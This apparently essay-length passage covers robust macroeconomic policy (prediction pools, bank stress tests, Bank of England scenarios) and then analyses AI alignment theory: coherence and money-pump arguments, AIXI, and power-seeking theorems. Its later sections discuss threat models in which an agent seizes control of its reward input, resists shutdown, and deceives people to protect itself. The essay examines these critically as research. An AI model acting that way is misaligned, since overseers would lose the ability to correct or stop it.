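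Kuester and Wieland then asked what probabilities would make the worst-case rule the best choice for someone who minimizes expected loss. Those probabilities put very heavy weight on the economy that was hardest to stabilize, more than most policymakers would accept. The worst-case rule was also more sensitive to small mistakes in carrying it out. They recommended a compromise that uses probabilities but gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Their advice is sensible and resembles a 1952 test by the statistician I. J. Good, which Hansen and Sargent themselves quote in a later paper. Good thought a worst-case solution reasonable only if the probabilities that would justify it are reasonable too.

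The idea of testing rules across models thus came before the crisis, but the testing became much easier afterwards. The economist Volker Wieland and his co-authors built a shared archive of models that run on one platform, to encourage a "comparative instead of insular approach" to building models. The archive, described on IMFS's *Macroeconomic Model Data Base (MMB)* page, now has more than 160 models, with code to replicate each one, and the project was still publishing new versions in December 2025. Anyone with a new model can check whether its conclusions about policy hold in older ones.

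This is probably the best supported of the practices so far, because it has revealed failures that nobody could have found using a single model. But the evidence comes from simulated economies. A large archive can also make economists overconfident if most of its models are based on the same few earlier ones.

### Letting the weights move

Forecasters had one DSGE model with a financial friction that did better in the crisis, and one without it that did better on average. A prediction pool uses both. Each model gives a probability to every possible outcome y, and the pool mixes them:

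p(y) = λ × p(y | with friction) + (1 − λ) × p(y | without friction)

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Combining forecasts is an old idea, which John Bates and Clive Granger had already studied in 1969. Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide (2014), in *Dynamic prediction pools*, let the weight λ change over time according to how well each model has recently done.

The standard alternative is to update the probability that each model is true, but this can react far too slowly. Suppose that in each of twenty calm quarters, the model without the friction assigns the actual outcome 1.5 times as much probability as its rival. These ratios multiply, so the odds against the model with the friction end up above 3,000 to 1. Then a crisis begins, and in each quarter that model assigns the outcome ten times as much probability as the other. The odds against it are still more than 300 to 1 after one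 quarter, and they don't turn in its favour until the crisis has lasted a year. The calculation assumes that the same model is true throughout, so it never discounts old evidence. A pool with a moving weight treats both models as wrong in ways that matter more at some times than at others.

Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide tested their pool on forecasts of American output growth and inflation from 1992 to 2011. The weight on the model with financial friction rose in periods of financial distress and fell in quiet ones. Using only what forecasters could have known at each date, the pool adjusted quickly enough to forecast better than equal weights, fixed weights or the standard updating of probabilities. This direct evidence that the practice helps came after 2008. It also strengthens the case for keeping a model with a poor average record.

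However, the pool's weights depend on past errors, so they can't shift until something has started to go wrong. No weighting could have predicted the collapse of late 2008, because both models missed it. The test also covers only one severe crisis, and the economists already knew about it when they chose the two models.

### Stress tests for banks

In a stress test, a regulator writes down a bad scenario and calculates whether each bank would survive it, without estimating how likely the scenario is. Banks and regulators ran stress tests before 2008, but the method became famous after the United States used it in the spring of 2009, when investors did not know which banks were solvent.

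The Federal Reserve and other regulators examined the 19 largest American bank holding companies. In the worse of two scenarios, the economy shrank by 3.3% and house prices fell by 22% in 2009, then the economy barely grew and unemployment averaged 10.3% in 2010. The regulators estimated that the banks would lose about $600 billion over the two years in that scenario. In May 2009 they published the results for each bank and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion in capital. The Treasury promised to supply whatever a bank couldn't raise from investors, and only one of the ten, the car lender GMAC, needed more public money.

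Many economists credit the test with restoring confidence in the banks. That seems plausible, because investors finally had figures they could compare across banks. But the Treasury's promise surely helped too, and the economy began to recover that summer, so nobody can say how much the test achieved alone. Critics said at the time that the scenario was too mild, since unemployment had already reached 8.9% by April. The scenario was meant to be severe, but it came close to what happened. Unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, above the scenario's 8.9%, and 9.6% in 2010, below the scenario's figure for that year.

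Other stress tests have failed badly. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant American mortgage companies, kept passing their regulator's test until shortly before the government took control of them in September 2008. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) gives two main reasons. The regulator had never updated its model of how borrowers default, and its scenario for house prices was too mild. In July 2010, European regulators tested 91 banks and found that only seven needed more capital, €3.5 billion in all. The large Irish banks passed, but by the end of November Ireland had agreed to an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

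A stress test can also assume a severe shock of the wrong kind. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds. It was not yet subject to the Federal Reserve's annual stress test. The test might not have helped anyway, because the severe scenarios in those years combined a recession with low or falling interest rates.

Regulators have reasonable grounds both for publishing the models behind these tests and for keeping them secret. Publication lets outsiders find a model's mistakes, but it also lets banks shift into assets whose risk the model understates, and they may all shift into the same ones. American banking groups sued the Federal Reserve over the secrecy of its test in 2024, and in October 2025 the Fed proposed publishing its models for comment. However, the model for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac failed even though it was public.

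### Scenarios at the Bank of England

In 2023, the Bank of England commissioned Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. He published his review in April 2024 with twelve recommendations, and the Bank accepted them all (Bank of England, 2024). Bernanke found that the Bank forecast about as well as other central banks and private forecasters in Britain. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, also found the Bank's inflation forecasts accurate by common benchmarks, despite the large errors of recent years.

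The review was more critical of the Bank's models and data systems, and of its heavy reliance on a single central forecast. In calm times, the Committee could raise or lower its interest rate depending on whether that forecast was above or below target, and use the same forecast to explain the decision to the public. This works poorly when nobody is sure how the economy behaves. Bernanke recommended that the Committee regularly add alternative scenarios and give up its fan charts, which show the uncertainty around a forecast as widening bands of colour. The Bank also promised to study its forecast errors routinely, and its January 2026 evaluation is one result.

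The Bank of England, like other central banks, had used scenarios before, but not as a regular part of its decisions. Clare Lombardelli, the Bank's deputy governor for monetary policy, describes the first trials of this approach in *Managing the present, shaping the future* (2024). The Committee had set out three "cases" for British inflation. In the first, inflation would fade along with the energy and food shocks that had caused it. In the second, it would fade only if interest rates stayed high enough for longer to weaken demand. In the third, wage and price setting had changed, and inflation might settle nearer 3% than 2%. The staff based their main forecast on the second case and worked out a suitable path for interest rates in all three. They also examined what would happen if the Committee chose the path for one case and a different case turned out to be true. This is much like testing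 a policy rule in several models, except that the Committee had a real decision to make.

Over the following year, the scenarios clarified the Committee's disagreement but did not settle it. The Bank's November 2024 forecast put inflation at 2.8% in the third quarter of 2025. By October 2025, the Bank expected the September figure to be 4%, according to *Evolving UK monetary policy in an evolving world* (Pill, 2025). The Committee had already discussed a case in which inflation stayed high, but Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist, reports that its members still disagreed about which case they were in. Most put more weight on one-time rises in food prices, taxes and regulated prices. Pill thought it more likely that wage and price setting had changed, and voted several times for slower cuts in interest rates.

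In a later speech, *Robustness*, Pill (2026) discusses how a committee can get from several scenarios to one decision. He imagines two accounts of inflation and compares how well policy rules perform under each. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Rule | Loss if account 1 is true | Loss if account 2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to account 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Tuned to account 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Compromise, good version | 3 | 3 |
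| Compromise, poor version | 6 | 6 |

If the good compromise is available, a committee that minimizes its worst-case loss chooses it. So does a committee that minimizes expected loss, as long as it gives each account a probability between 25% and 75%, so the choice of method hardly matters. If only the poor compromise is available, the first committee still chooses it, because its worst-case loss is 6 and that of a tuned rule is 9. The second committee never does, because even at equal probabilities either tuned rule has an average loss of only 5. It also switches abruptly from one tuned rule to the other when the probability of account 1 falls from 51% to 49%. Pill concludes that a committee in this situation should look at scenarios that really differ, because small adjustments to a favourite model can miss policies that are quite different and possibly better.

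Pill gave the speech in March 2026, shortly after war in the Gulf had pushed up energy prices. He considered two explanations for why inflation had lasted so long after 2022. One was that the labour market had been tight, which it no longer was. The other was that wage and price setting had changed, in which case inflation from the new shock might last as well. He leaned towards the second but allowed for the first, and joined a unanimous vote to hold the interest rate at 3.75%. His reasoning is clear, but someone with a single model and ordinary caution could have voted the same way.

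Since November 2025, the Bank's quarterly report has had a section on risks and scenarios, and each Committee member has explained their own vote in the minutes. Pill acknowledges that people in the media, the markets and politics are impatient because they had hoped for a more sudden change. He was tempted to say that the reform would never be finished, because the economy keeps changing. *Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers* (Aikman and Barwell, 2026) reports a wide debate about what the review left out. Some economists and analysts who follow the Bank discuss whether the Committee should publish its preferred path for interest rates, and whether the staff should be responsible for the forecast. Lombardelli worries that a published path would suggest more certainty about future rates than anyone has.

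Former members of the Committee still consider scenarios the best way forward, according to Central Banking's *BoE’s scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members*. Their opinion is informed, but there is no measured result yet. Scenarios are meant to prepare the Committee for a forecast that turns out wrong, so a fairer test than forecast accuracy would be whether the Committee changes course sooner when that happens. A few years of votes will not be enough to tell.

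### Different models for different jobs

Blanchard had written about the "dark corners" of the economy in 2014. In *On the Future of Macroeconomic Models* (2018), he sorted models into five kinds by purpose and argued that much of the dispute over DSGE models came from expecting one kind to serve every purpose.

| Kind of model | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Foundational | Making a deep theoretical point, without claiming to match reality closely |
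| DSGE | Exploring what particular imperfections, such as sticky prices, do to a whole economy |
| Policy | Estimating the effects of actual shocks and policies |
| Toy | Getting a quick first answer, or teaching |
| Forecasting | Predicting as accurately as possible, with or without theory |

Each kind of model has its own standard. A policy model, for example, has to fit the data, even if its theory is looser than a DSGE modeller would like. Central banks had worked roughly this way for decades, using statistical models for forecasting and larger ones for policy. After the crisis, Blanchard openly defended this division when many researchers still hoped for the kind of all-purpose "machine" that Kocherlakota had criticized.

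Nobody has tested whether sorting models this way improves decisions, but simple equations have often forecast as well as DSGE models, which supports part of the scheme. Blanchard's critics could also object that an economist whose policy model fails can say afterwards that it was only meant to make a theoretical point. To prevent this, modellers would have to state a model's purpose before anyone sees how well it performs.

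## Must a capable AI act as an expected-utility maximizer?

Friedman's "as if" defence depends on a mechanism that pushes behaviour towards the ideal, and alignment theorists have proposed one for AI. They argue that an agent whose choices don't fit one consistent ranking will sometimes give up resources for nothing. A highly capable agent would not do this, so on this view it must behave like an expected-utility maximizer, whatever happens inside it. If this coherence argument works, researchers can predict something about AI systems not yet built. The argument has serious gaps, but a weaker version is defensible.

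### The axioms and the theorem

The argument rests on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns an agent that chooses between lotteries, each of which gives every outcome some probability. The agent's preferences have to satisfy four axioms:

1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
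2. Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z when the chance of Z is small enough, but not when that chance is large enough.
4. Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still does after someone mixes the same chance of Z into both.

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function U such that

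the agent likes L at least as much as M exactly when Σ L(o) × U(o) ≥ Σ M(o) × U(o)

where L(o) and M(o) are the probabilities that the two lotteries give to outcome o. As Levine notes, the preferences fix U completely except for its zero point and its unit, much as with temperature scales.

The delivery robot from the first section shows how utilities can be derived from preferences. We can assign a utility of 10 to a parcel that arrives on time and 0 to one that is lost. The utility of a late parcel then depends on which gamble between "on time" and "lost" the robot ranks equal to it. If that gamble has a 40% chance of "on time", a late parcel has a utility of 4. The main road has a 70% chance of on-time delivery and a 30% chance of late delivery. Independence allows us to replace "late" with the equivalent gamble, which makes the main road as good as an 82% chance of arriving on time and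 an 18% chance of losing the parcel. The shortcut has a 90% chance of on-time delivery and a 10% chance of loss, so the robot takes it.

The robot doesn't have to calculate any of this. The theorem also gives no reason to expect that a robot, or anything else, will satisfy the axioms.

### Money pumps

Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2007 that agents that break the axioms expose themselves to pointless losses. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats his example of someone who would rather be in Oakland than San Francisco, in San Francisco than San Jose, and in San Jose than Oakland. She will keep paying for taxis, and every third ride will take her back to where she started, a pattern philosophers call a money pump.

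A passenger who saw this coming could stop taking taxis. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a scheme that also works on people who plan ahead. In a taxi version, the passenger is in Oakland and a driver asks for a dollar to leave her alone. If she refuses, he will offer her a free ride to San Francisco, and if she refuses that too, a free ride to San Jose. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would accept the ride to San Jose, because she prefers it to Oakland. She would therefore accept the earlier ride to San Francisco, which she prefers to San Jose. If she refuses to pay, she will end up in San Francisco, and she would rather lose a dollar and stay in Oakland. So she pays, although she could have stayed for nothing by refusing all three offers.

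The alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He argued that an agent must be following a dominated strategy unless we can describe it as maximizing expected utility, and claimed that a family of theorems supports this. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. On this argument, sufficiently advanced AI systems will act as expected-utility maximizers if they avoid dominated strategies.

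In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) reports that none of the theorems people cite shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. Other results show that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that are certain to lose, but these results restrict beliefs, not preferences. A theorem by the statistician Abraham Wald comes closest. It connects undominated strategies with expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

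Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied with a short theorem that if an agent can put a price on any switch between two states of the world, and nobody can pump money out of it, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than maximizing expected utility. Both accepted that the argument needs completeness as an extra assumption, and by the end they disagreed mainly about what counts as a "coherence theorem".

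### The egg and the album

An agent that has to choose will choose something, but its preferences can still be incomplete, as Thornley explains. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but may still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar, even though the egg with a dollar is better than the egg alone.

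The agent prefers the egg with the dollar (A+) to the egg alone (A), and it doesn't rank the album (B) against either. It starts with A+. Someone offers B for A+, and the agent may accept because it doesn't prefer A+ to B. Then someone offers A for B, and again it may accept. If it makes both trades, it ends up with the egg but no dollar, when it could have kept the dollar too.

Unlike the taxi passenger, this agent can refuse at either step without going against its preferences. Thornley therefore proposes that an agent should never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent that has given up A+ for the album (B) will then refuse A, which avoids the loss while leaving its preferences incomplete.

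The rule would be a disadvantage if it sometimes forced the agent to act against its preferences. Suppose the agent has turned down X, and the rule now forbids Y because Y is worse than X. This goes against the agent's preferences only if the remaining option, Z, is worse than Y. But then Z is worse than X too, and an agent that knew what was coming would not have given up X for a choice between Y and Z. This proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which offers it will get, and that it can reason backwards.

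A slightly broader version of the rule also accounts for future trades by excluding any sequence that leads to a worse result than another available sequence. The table compares this version with two simpler rules.

| Rule | Has A+, can swap it for B, then B for A | Has A, can swap it for B, then B for A+ |
|---|---|---|
| Choose freely between unranked options | May end with A | May end with A |
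| Trade only for something strictly better | Keeps A+ | Stuck with A |
| Exclude results worse than another available one | Ends with A+ or B | Ends with B or A+ |

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) turned this idea into a formal rule for choosing among plans and proved that an agent following it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The result holds even when some events depend on chance. An agent can therefore avoid money pumps without maximizing expected utility.

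Gustafsson's strongest case for completeness uses a longer scheme. Suppose the agent owns the egg and doesn't rank any version of the egg against any version of the album. First, it can pay $1 to keep the egg, which ends the scheme. If it refuses, it can pay $2 to keep the egg. If it refuses again, it can take the album. If it refuses that too, it chooses between the egg for free and a scratched album. At this last step it might pick the scratched album, so a cautious agent would take the undamaged one at the third step. At the second step, it would therefore be choosing between the album and the egg minus $2, and it might pay the $2. To avoid that, it pays $1 at the first step, although it could have kept the egg for free.

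This reasoning assumes that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still get. Gustafsson defends the assumption by treating options the agent has already turned down as sunk costs. Petersen's agent doesn't satisfy this assumption. It can plan to keep the egg for free, and it won't take the scratched album once it has refused the undamaged one. Gustafsson may be right that such an agent isn't fully rational, but the coherence argument is a prediction about what AI systems will do, and a system that remembers what it has refused could follow the rule quite easily.

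Incomplete preferences raise problems besides money pumps. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes gets the egg and which gets the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. Taking the left box seems reasonable, because it offers the same chances as the right one plus a dollar. Yet however the coin landed, the agent doesn't prefer what is in the left box to what is in the right one. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues for taking the left box, against a rival principle that permits either. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proves that incomplete preferences over a rich enough set of options conflict with a group of plausible principles, including independence. These are good reasons to find incompleteness awkward, but neither problem makes an agent lose money.

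### Is it worth avoiding every loss?

The coherence argument also assumes that capable AI systems will avoid all dominated strategies. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who argued in 2023 that avoiding them all has limited benefits and considerable drawbacks.

Bales points out that nobody gains from being immune to a purely hypothetical money pump. A real one requires someone who knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right things to trade. An agent with perfectly consistent preferences can still lose everything to a fraudster, a better-informed investor or someone with a gun. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that in a competitive market, other traders may drive out those who try to run money pumps, which would protect people with inconsistent preferences.

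Effort spent making a system's preferences consistent can't go toward improving its knowledge of, say, finance. Consistency can also take a great deal of computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that for a large class of utility functions, no agent can work out in a reasonable amount of time which choices obey the axioms. An agent with such a utility function can only maximize it approximately. Moll makes a similar complaint about models in which households must forecast the whole distribution of wealth.

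Bales's best example is a company board. Suppose Alice ranks three projects X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y. Majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The board's preferences are cyclic, like the taxi passenger's, yet boards that vote by majority have long survived in competitive markets. Either the losses from cyclic preferences are rare or voting has advantages that outweigh them.

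Bales still expects training to push AI systems some way towards expected-utility maximization, especially in situations that they often meet and where inconsistency would actually leave them worse off. This is a sensible reading of the evidence, and these situations resemble the circumstances Friedman lists in which a formula works.

### A utility function for every behaviour

Shah raised a different problem. Knowing only that an AI system maximizes expected utility would tell us nothing about what it would do, because any history of behaviour maximizes a utility function that rates that history above all others. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits Shah with this point and also concludes that consistency with the axioms excludes no behaviour.

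Even the taxi passenger can be described as a maximizer. Perhaps she values being in San Jose at one o'clock, in San Francisco at two and in Oakland at three, and gladly pays for each ride. We can call her inconsistent only if we assume that she cares which city she is in but not when. Gustafsson deals with this by requiring that two outcomes count as the same if a rational agent would have to be indifferent between them. This may work for people, since we know roughly what they care about, but applying it to a future AI system means assuming much of what the argument was supposed to show.

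*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* condenses Shah's argument to two premises: any behaviour maximizes some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. Being a maximizer in this weak sense therefore doesn't make a system goal-directed. The comment accepts the logic but argues that Shah overlooked an important connection between consistent preferences and goals. Shah believes there are plausible arguments for expecting goal-directed AI, but denies that coherence arguments alone justify that expectation.

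An unrestricted utility function is even more flexible than the collection of macroeconomic models that Noah Smith complained about. The function becomes informative when a researcher says in advance what it may depend on. For example, the claim that an AI system cares only about the number of paperclips in the world rules out a great deal and could easily be false.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that agents don't need complete preferences to be rational, that exact maximization is usually too hard to compute, and that the bare claim that an AI maximizes something predicts little. They recommend studying how particular training methods shape a system, what markets will reward, and what a system can do with limited computation. They also think developers should not try to give an AI a single consistent ranking of everything. People often can't rank their own values against each other, so an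 AI that ranks them anyway may steer people towards choices they haven't made.

They instead recommend something closer to a tool, with consistent preferences within one task and none about the world beyond it. For example, a program that proves theorems stops when it finds a proof or runs out of time, and has no reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most existing AI systems were of this kind, but the description fits the newest ones less well. Levine reports that by May 2026, AI agents were succeeding about half the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person around sixteen hours. Systems that handle such long tasks across many programs and websites may still lack goals beyond the task, but they are no longer too simple to have such goals.

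### Pressure to fill the gaps

Defenders of the coherence argument reply that agents with incomplete preferences have a reason to complete them. *Why Not Subagents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) illustrates this with two friends who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John would veto a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a switch from anchovy to pepperoni.

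Suppose that over 100 evenings John and David would end up with mushroom pizza 30 times and anchovy 30 times. They sign a contract under which John accepts anchovy on ten of the mushroom evenings and David accepts pepperoni on ten of the anchovy evenings. They still eat anchovy 30 times, but they eat pepperoni ten more times and mushroom ten fewer, which leaves both better off. Wentworth and Lorell show that contracts of this type, with the right use of chance, can improve results whenever a gap resembles the one between the egg and the album. The pair has nothing more to gain only when no such gap is left and they act like a single maximizer.

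Thornley answered that the friends need a contract only because they judge each trade by itself. If they knew that pepperoni would be offered later, the forward-looking rule would lead them to accept anchovy first without a contract. Wentworth replied that real agents seldom know which trades they will be offered, which is a fair objection to the simplest version of the rule. Petersen's proofs partly answer this objection because they cover agents that can assign probabilities to future offers, but agents also receive offers they never imagined.

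Wentworth and Petersen also disagree about what an agent does once it has picked a plan. In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objects that Petersen's agent makes one arbitrary choice at the start and then behaves as though its preferences were complete. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we can't infer that it prefers hay. Tomorrow it may go for the water. Petersen is right about what we can infer, but Wentworth's worry is practical. Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to build AI systems that don't mind whether people shut them down. Wentworth argues that, for this purpose, what the system does after choosing its plan matters more than which other plans it would have found acceptable.

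Wentworth and Lorell also apply their argument to economics. If a market's traders had made every worthwhile contract, the market would act like one maximizer and so have a representative agent. Most economists deny that real markets have one. If they are right, some worthwhile contracts are missing, and anyone who could arrange them should be able to take a share of the gains. Wentworth and Lorell therefore ask these economists, "if there's no representative agent, then why aren't you rich yet?" HANK models suggest an answer. Many real households, like those in the models, can't insure against losing income, even though lenders and insurers have had a profit motive to offer such insurance for generations. That incentive hasn't completed the market, and a similar incentive may not be enough inside an AI system. The parallel is imperfect, because a training process can change a whole system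 at once without needing millions of people to agree to contracts.

The more general reply is that training and competition select for systems that waste less. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defends this version of the argument, in which selection pushes systems toward goal-directed behavior but doesn't guarantee it. Levine adds that reinforcement learning, the main method for training AI agents, has an explicit objective, the reward. But Levine also warns that a trained system often doesn't adopt the reward as its own goal, especially in conditions unlike those of its training. Selection can therefore make a system more efficient without determining which goal it pursues.

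Money-pump arguments are therefore not enough to establish the strong claim that a capable AI must be an expected-utility maximizer. Something would have to make the AI's preferences complete, and training would have to remove even the inconsistencies that nobody will ever exploit. Defenders of the claim would also have to say which outcomes the utility function covers. Most arguments about AI risk need only a system that has goals in the wider world and pursues them competently most of the time. A firm whose board has inconsistent preferences, as in Bales's example, can still buy up its rivals. Approximate maximization would be enough for these arguments, but whether training produces such goals is an empirical question.

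Critics who hope to make AI safer through incomplete preferences also need training to leave the gaps in those preferences, and they need the system not to close them later by itself. Thornley concedes that an agent with preferential gaps may have no particular reason to preserve them. He also wrote in 2023 that he was still trying to work out whether training would make complete preferences hard to avoid.

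## What do theorems about optimal and unbounded agents show?

Theorists can ask what a perfect maximizer would do, whether or not a capable AI has to be one. The best-known answers concern whether the agent would take over the source of its reward, avoid shutdown, or let a person stop it. Each answer depends mostly on a few assumptions that trained AI systems may not satisfy.

### AIXI and its reward

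AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, deals with an unknown world in steps. At each step it acts, then receives an observation o and a reward r, which is a number. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give its rule for choosing the action a at step k when the last step is m:

aₖ = arg max over aₖ of Σ(oₖ, rₖ) … max over aₘ of Σ(oₘ, rₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here q is a computer program that might generate everything AIXI observes. The last sum covers every program that, given AIXI's actions, would produce exactly its past observations and rewards, followed by the future ones under consideration. Each program has weight 2^−ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so simpler worlds count for more, and a ten-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of a twenty-bit one. The alternating maxima and sums mean that AIXI picks the best action, averages over what it might then receive,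 picks the best next action in each case, and so on to the end.

No computer can run AIXI, because it needs the output of every possible program, including programs that never finish. But under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every world that a computer could simulate.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that an advanced agent of roughly this kind would probably seize control of its reward. Suppose human operators watch the agent and type in a score. As long as they score honestly, the agent's experience fits equally well with the hypothesis that its reward depends on the operators' satisfaction and the hypothesis that it depends on the keyboard input. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes a similar pair of hypotheses and points out that an ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from testing which is right, which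 it could do here by taking over the keyboard.

Suppose that honest work earns a reward of 0.8 a day out of a possible 1, and that the agent plans for 1,000 days. If reward depends on the operators' satisfaction, the agent loses 0.8 by spending a day on the keyboard. If reward depends on the keyboard, the agent gains 0.2 a day for 1,000 days, or 200. The experiment is therefore worthwhile if the agent gives the keyboard hypothesis a probability above about 0.4%. For an agent that plans only ten days ahead, the threshold is about 29%.

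Once an agent finds that the keyboard works, it has a reason to stop anyone from taking it back. According to the 2020 paper, keeping it securely could plausibly require controlling all existing infrastructure. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that the prospect of tampering later would give an agent reasons to protect itself and deceive people in the meantime.

The 2022 argument has six assumptions, here in simplified form:

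1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of explanations for how its world works.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts accordingly.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers would prefer.
4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with enough ways to act can probably manage it.
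6. A sufficiently advanced agent can usually beat a weaker one in a contest that it is possible to win.

The third assumption is doubtful for an agent that has only ever seen chessboards, because "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about some computer's memory. The fourth fails for a short-sighted agent, because an experiment uses up much of the time the agent cares about.

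The argument also depends on the agent planning to maximize its future reward. AIXI does so by definition. Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist who works on AIXI, notes in *Modeling versus Implementation* that standard reinforcement learning instead trains a system on a reward signal, and the system later carries out what it has learned. Defenders of the argument reply that some tasks can't be done well without pursuing reward deliberately. For example, an agent that gets fifty tries at an unfamiliar video game has to work out where the points come from. This is a good reply for systems that keep learning from reward during use, but a weaker one for systems whose training has ended.

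The conclusion also depends on the agent's design. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes agents for which tampering does not help them reach their goals. For instance, an agent could judge all its plans by its current reward function, so it would gain nothing by rewriting that function. The 2020 paper proposes an agent that follows a worst-case rule like the ones economists studied. This agent keeps working because taking the keyboard would achieve little if the operators' satisfaction is what counts.

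*AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrates the incentive in a small grid world, where one tile lets the agent replace every reward with a number of about 10¹⁶, far more than it could earn through ordinary play. But the programmer put the tile there, so the demonstration doesn't show how easily an agent could find such an opportunity in the real world.

### Counting reward functions

An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward possible in a given environment, whether or not any training process would find it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* what such policies have in common when nobody knows the reward.

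Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or stay on and go to A, B or C, where it remains. Each of these four outcomes has a reward drawn independently from the same distribution. Ties aside, each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown three times in four.

Turner and his co-authors define a state's power as roughly the reward per step that an optimal agent can get from there, averaged over the possible reward functions. If each reward in the example is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and staying on has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

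The theorem doesn't need random rewards. Suppose shutdown is worth 9, A 5, B 3 and C 1, so the agent shuts down at once. These four numbers can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the 9 in only six of them. Turner and colleagues call something true for "most" reward functions if, whichever function we start from, at least as many of its rearrangements favour it as oppose it. They prove that, in this sense, most reward functions make avoiding shutdown optimal for an agent that maximizes average reward over an unlimited future. This holds if the agent can't leave shutdown and could settle in other states instead. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best to avoid the ghosts, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

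The result depends on counting every rearrangement equally, an assumption the philosopher Thorstad (2024) calls "designer neutrality" in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Thorstad replies that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make. If developers reliably gave the highest reward to shutdown on request, the other 18 rearrangements would never occur.

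Thorstad's best objection is in a later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it can do only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states in the four-outcome example, there are twelve outcomes in all, and the best one is in Dreamland three times in four. The same method of counting now implies that most agents would choose to enter Dreamland.

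A defender can accept this, but then developers would have an easy way to make AI safe. The more natural reply is that a sophisticated agent would see that the nine states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad sympathizes with this reply but points out that it gives up the counting method. The number of states in a model depends partly on how the modeller chose to describe the world, so the count is informative only if the states differ in ways that the agent's goals are likely to reflect. The states may well differ in this way for most things a working AI could do, but that is a claim about the agent's goals, and the theorem doesn't establish it.

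### From optimal policies to trained systems

The theorem has no direct implications for the policies that training finds. Turner explained in a comment that his theorems assume an agent that computes the optimal policy for its reward function, whereas training adjusts a system step by step on limited experience and usually stops well short of the optimum. Two systems can also earn the same reward throughout training and then behave differently in a situation that never came up, such as a first real opportunity to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues wrote that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, and hoped that later work would extend the theory to such policies.

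He has criticized the work himself. In an early correction, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, he called one of his results "a bit tautological" because both sides of an equation depended on the same variable. From 2022 he made a more fundamental criticism, arguing that rewards shape a network's habits during training and that the network need not adopt reward as its goal. If so, we can infer little about what a trained network will do from knowing which policy would earn the most reward.

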